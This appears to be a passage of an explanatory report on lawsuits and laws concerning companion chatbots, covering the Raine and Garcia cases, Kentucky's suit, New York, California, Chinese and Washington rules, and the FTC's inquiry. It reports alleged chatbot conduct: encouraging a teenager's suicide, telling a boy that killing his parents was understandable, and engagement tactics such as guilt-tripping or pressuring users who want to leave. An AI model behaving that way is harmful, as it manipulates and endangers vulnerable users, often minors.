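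In its November 2025 court response to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms of use, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyers say that it often gave no warning. These claims can both be true, because even if each of 100 referrals followed a different flagged message, only about 27% of the 377 flagged messages would have led to one.

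The company also said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and the complaint quotes a message in which he says they began when he was about 11. That history doesn't defeat the claim, because the family needs to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in his death. The defence of misuse is also limited, because makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager using ChatGPT without his parents' permission is easy to foresee.

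OpenAI has since added protections. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and now tests every new model for emotional reliance before release, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. In California, plaintiffs can't use later improvements to prove negligence but can use them in a strict liability claim. This helps injured people show that a safer design was possible, but it could also make a company's lawyers wary of changes that its safety staff want.

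The Raine case appears to be still pending as of early October 2026, and other lawsuits have since used the same legal theory. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists the same seven claims on behalf of another bereaved family. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a living user sues on his own behalf and adds a claim of negligent undertaking, which generally applies to someone who takes on the job of protecting another person and does it carelessly. A chatbot that offers support in a crisis might fit that description.

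### The cases against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of chatting with the app's characters. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

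Conway did not decide whether the design had harmed Sewell, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the features Garcia blamed were defects. Another court may disagree with Conway on whether an app is a product.

A.F. (2025), a Texas mother who filed the second such suit, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration. The company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. She also alleged that a character had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. If so, the app undermined the only interruption the family controlled.

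Kentucky's Attorney General can sue without an injured child as plaintiff. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), filed on 8 January, the state alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children and put engagement before their wellbeing. It also alleges that the app is defective and that the company failed to warn parents. The state argues that the November 2025 ban on open-ended chat did not remove the danger, because children can enter a false birthdate and can still use Stories.

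The state cites the founders' work on LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot that the company had declined to release, as evidence that they knew of the risks. Noam Shazeer, one of the two founders, said in 2023 that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and that a start-up can move faster. The remark shows that he accepted some risk for the sake of speed, but not that he expected children to become dependent.

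Under US law, Character.AI's bankruptcy generally halts private claims against the company, but a state may continue a case that enforces its consumer protection laws. Kentucky could therefore still win an order requiring changes to the app, although it would have to seek any money alongside the company's other creditors.

| Case | Alleged | Acknowledged by the company | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
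| Raine | ChatGPT fostered dependence and encouraged a suicide | Safeguards can weaken in long chats, but OpenAI denies causing the death | No verdict known |
| Garcia | Character.AI's design contributed to a death | No liability known, settled in January 2026 | Most claims could proceed, no verdict |
| Kentucky | The company put engagement before children's wellbeing and failed to warn | No liability known | No ruling known |

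### New York's notice

Lawsuits come after the harm, whereas New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users during a chat that they are not communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a clear notice at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The requirement applies to users of any age.

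The text doesn't require the operator to suggest a break, and a conspicuous banner that leaves the chat running would probably satisfy it. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, a reprint of the governor's press release, nevertheless lists the duty under "Interrupt extended use".

New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under it, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Penalties for a 30-day month could reach $450,000, about 8% of the $5.3 million that Character.AI took in during August 2026. Showing a line of text every three hours costs far less, so companies have good reason to comply.

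### California's break reminder

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires break reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. At least every three hours of a continuing chat, the app must by default tell them to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. The law requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies show the notice anyway.

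Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a company failed once to show the reminder to each of a thousand injured minors, it would owe at least $1 million. But each minor would have to show that the missed reminder caused an injury, which is hard to do for a single reminder. The law also leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that shows every reminder on time can still face a suit like the Raines'.

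From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report how many minors saw a break reminder or stopped chatting afterwards, so the reports won't show whether the reminders work.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Chai's labelling rule, which rewards replies that users answer, matches the wording about response rates almost exactly. The earlier version also required the three-hour notice for all users. The legislature dropped both provisions, so the final law regulates an on-screen message but not how the model is trained.

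The two states' laws also cover different chatbots. California exempts a bot used "only" for tasks such as customer service or technical assistance. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned before the bill became law that it could cover a business assistant that also provides companionship. New York exempts systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. New York's exemption could apply more easily to ChatGPT than California's, since most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, even though some confide in it every night.

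### China's rules and Washington's ban

China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to show a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required companionship services to offer an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would rule out most replies that pressure a departing user to stay. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, but the final version may differ from the draft, including on the two-hour interval.

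House Bill 2225, a 2026 Washington State law that takes effect in January 2027, bars operators of companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors. One of its examples is a chatbot that simulates distress or guilt when a minor wants to leave. Pleading and emotional pressure fit that example, but hinting that the chatbot has something left to say, which kept people longest in De Freitas's experiments, doesn't simulate distress and may be harder to prosecute.

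| | New York | California | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the notice | All users | Known minors | All users |
| When | At the start, then at least every 3 hours | At least every 3 hours | After 2 hours of continuous use |
| What it must convey | The chatbot isn't human | Take a break, and the chatbot isn't human | Pause your use |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Injured users | Government regulators |

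### Two people who chat for two and a half hours

New York makes no distinction by age, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. If a 17-year-old and a 30-year-old each open a companion app at eight and chat until half past ten, both see a notice at eight that the chatbot isn't human, unless they have already had one that day. The next notice is due at eleven, after both have left.

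In California, the app's operator must tell the 17-year-old that she is talking to AI if it knows her age. If she has entered a false birthdate, the operator may treat her as an adult. Either way, she gets no break reminder, because she stops half an hour before it is due. The 30-year-old may see no notice. Under the Chinese draft, both would see a pop-up at ten o'clock.

Neither person would get a notice during the chat in either state. Ana would reach New York's three-hour limit at eleven, so the notice would appear as she was about to stop. California's interval is also longer than the two-hour daily limit that Character.AI had set for teenagers before it banned them from open-ended chat, so a teenager who kept to that limit would never have seen the reminder.

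What resets the timer also matters, as it does with Character.AI's one-hour notice. Neither California's law nor New York's section on notices defines how long a pause must last before a new interaction begins. If the clock restarts after half an hour of silence, someone can chat with a companion for four hours, from six to eight and again from nine to eleven, without reaching the limit.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

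On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the seven companies make money from user engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to protect children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

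As of early October 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have published findings from these orders. Its similar study of social media began with orders in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, long after the companies have replaced the models they were asked about. The answers could still be valuable, because the FTC can compel companies to explain how usage affects their income, which they rarely do voluntarily.

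### Whether "not human" reminders help

New York and California both require reminders that a chatbot isn't human. In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may be useless or even harmful. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know that it is software, and some confide in it because software won't judge them or gossip. For an isolated user, the reminder may only reinforce that the one "person" she talks to doesn't exist.

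The steering trials give some support to the first part of the argument. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many became attached anyway, so attachment doesn't depend on mistaking a chatbot for a person. The warning about distress is more speculative. A notice could plausibly hurt someone in the middle of a painful conversation, but no published trial appears to have measured how often this happens.

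Several of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. A standard notice might help someone who has only begun to wonder whether a chatbot is sentient. A person who already believes that the company is hiding a conscious being would probably see the notice as part of the cover-up. The notice also states only that the chatbot is not human, which doesn't rule out sentience.

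The objection applies much less to a plain suggestion to take a break, which doesn't comment on the relationship. California's reminder combines that suggestion with a notice that the chatbot is not human, so a study of the reminder couldn't show which message had helped or hurt. A company could find out by giving all minors the combined reminder, as the law requires, and randomly showing adults a break suggestion, a "not human" notice or both. In New York, where adults must be shown the "not human" notice, the company could still vary whether a break suggestion accompanies it.

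The timing of the notice may matter as much as its wording. A notice at the start of a chat reaches people before they are upset and informs the few who don't know they are talking to a machine. Three hours later, the same notice may interrupt someone who has just written that nobody else listens to her. New York's law requires the notice at both points, but a company could try to soften the interruption by adding a sentence about whom she might call.
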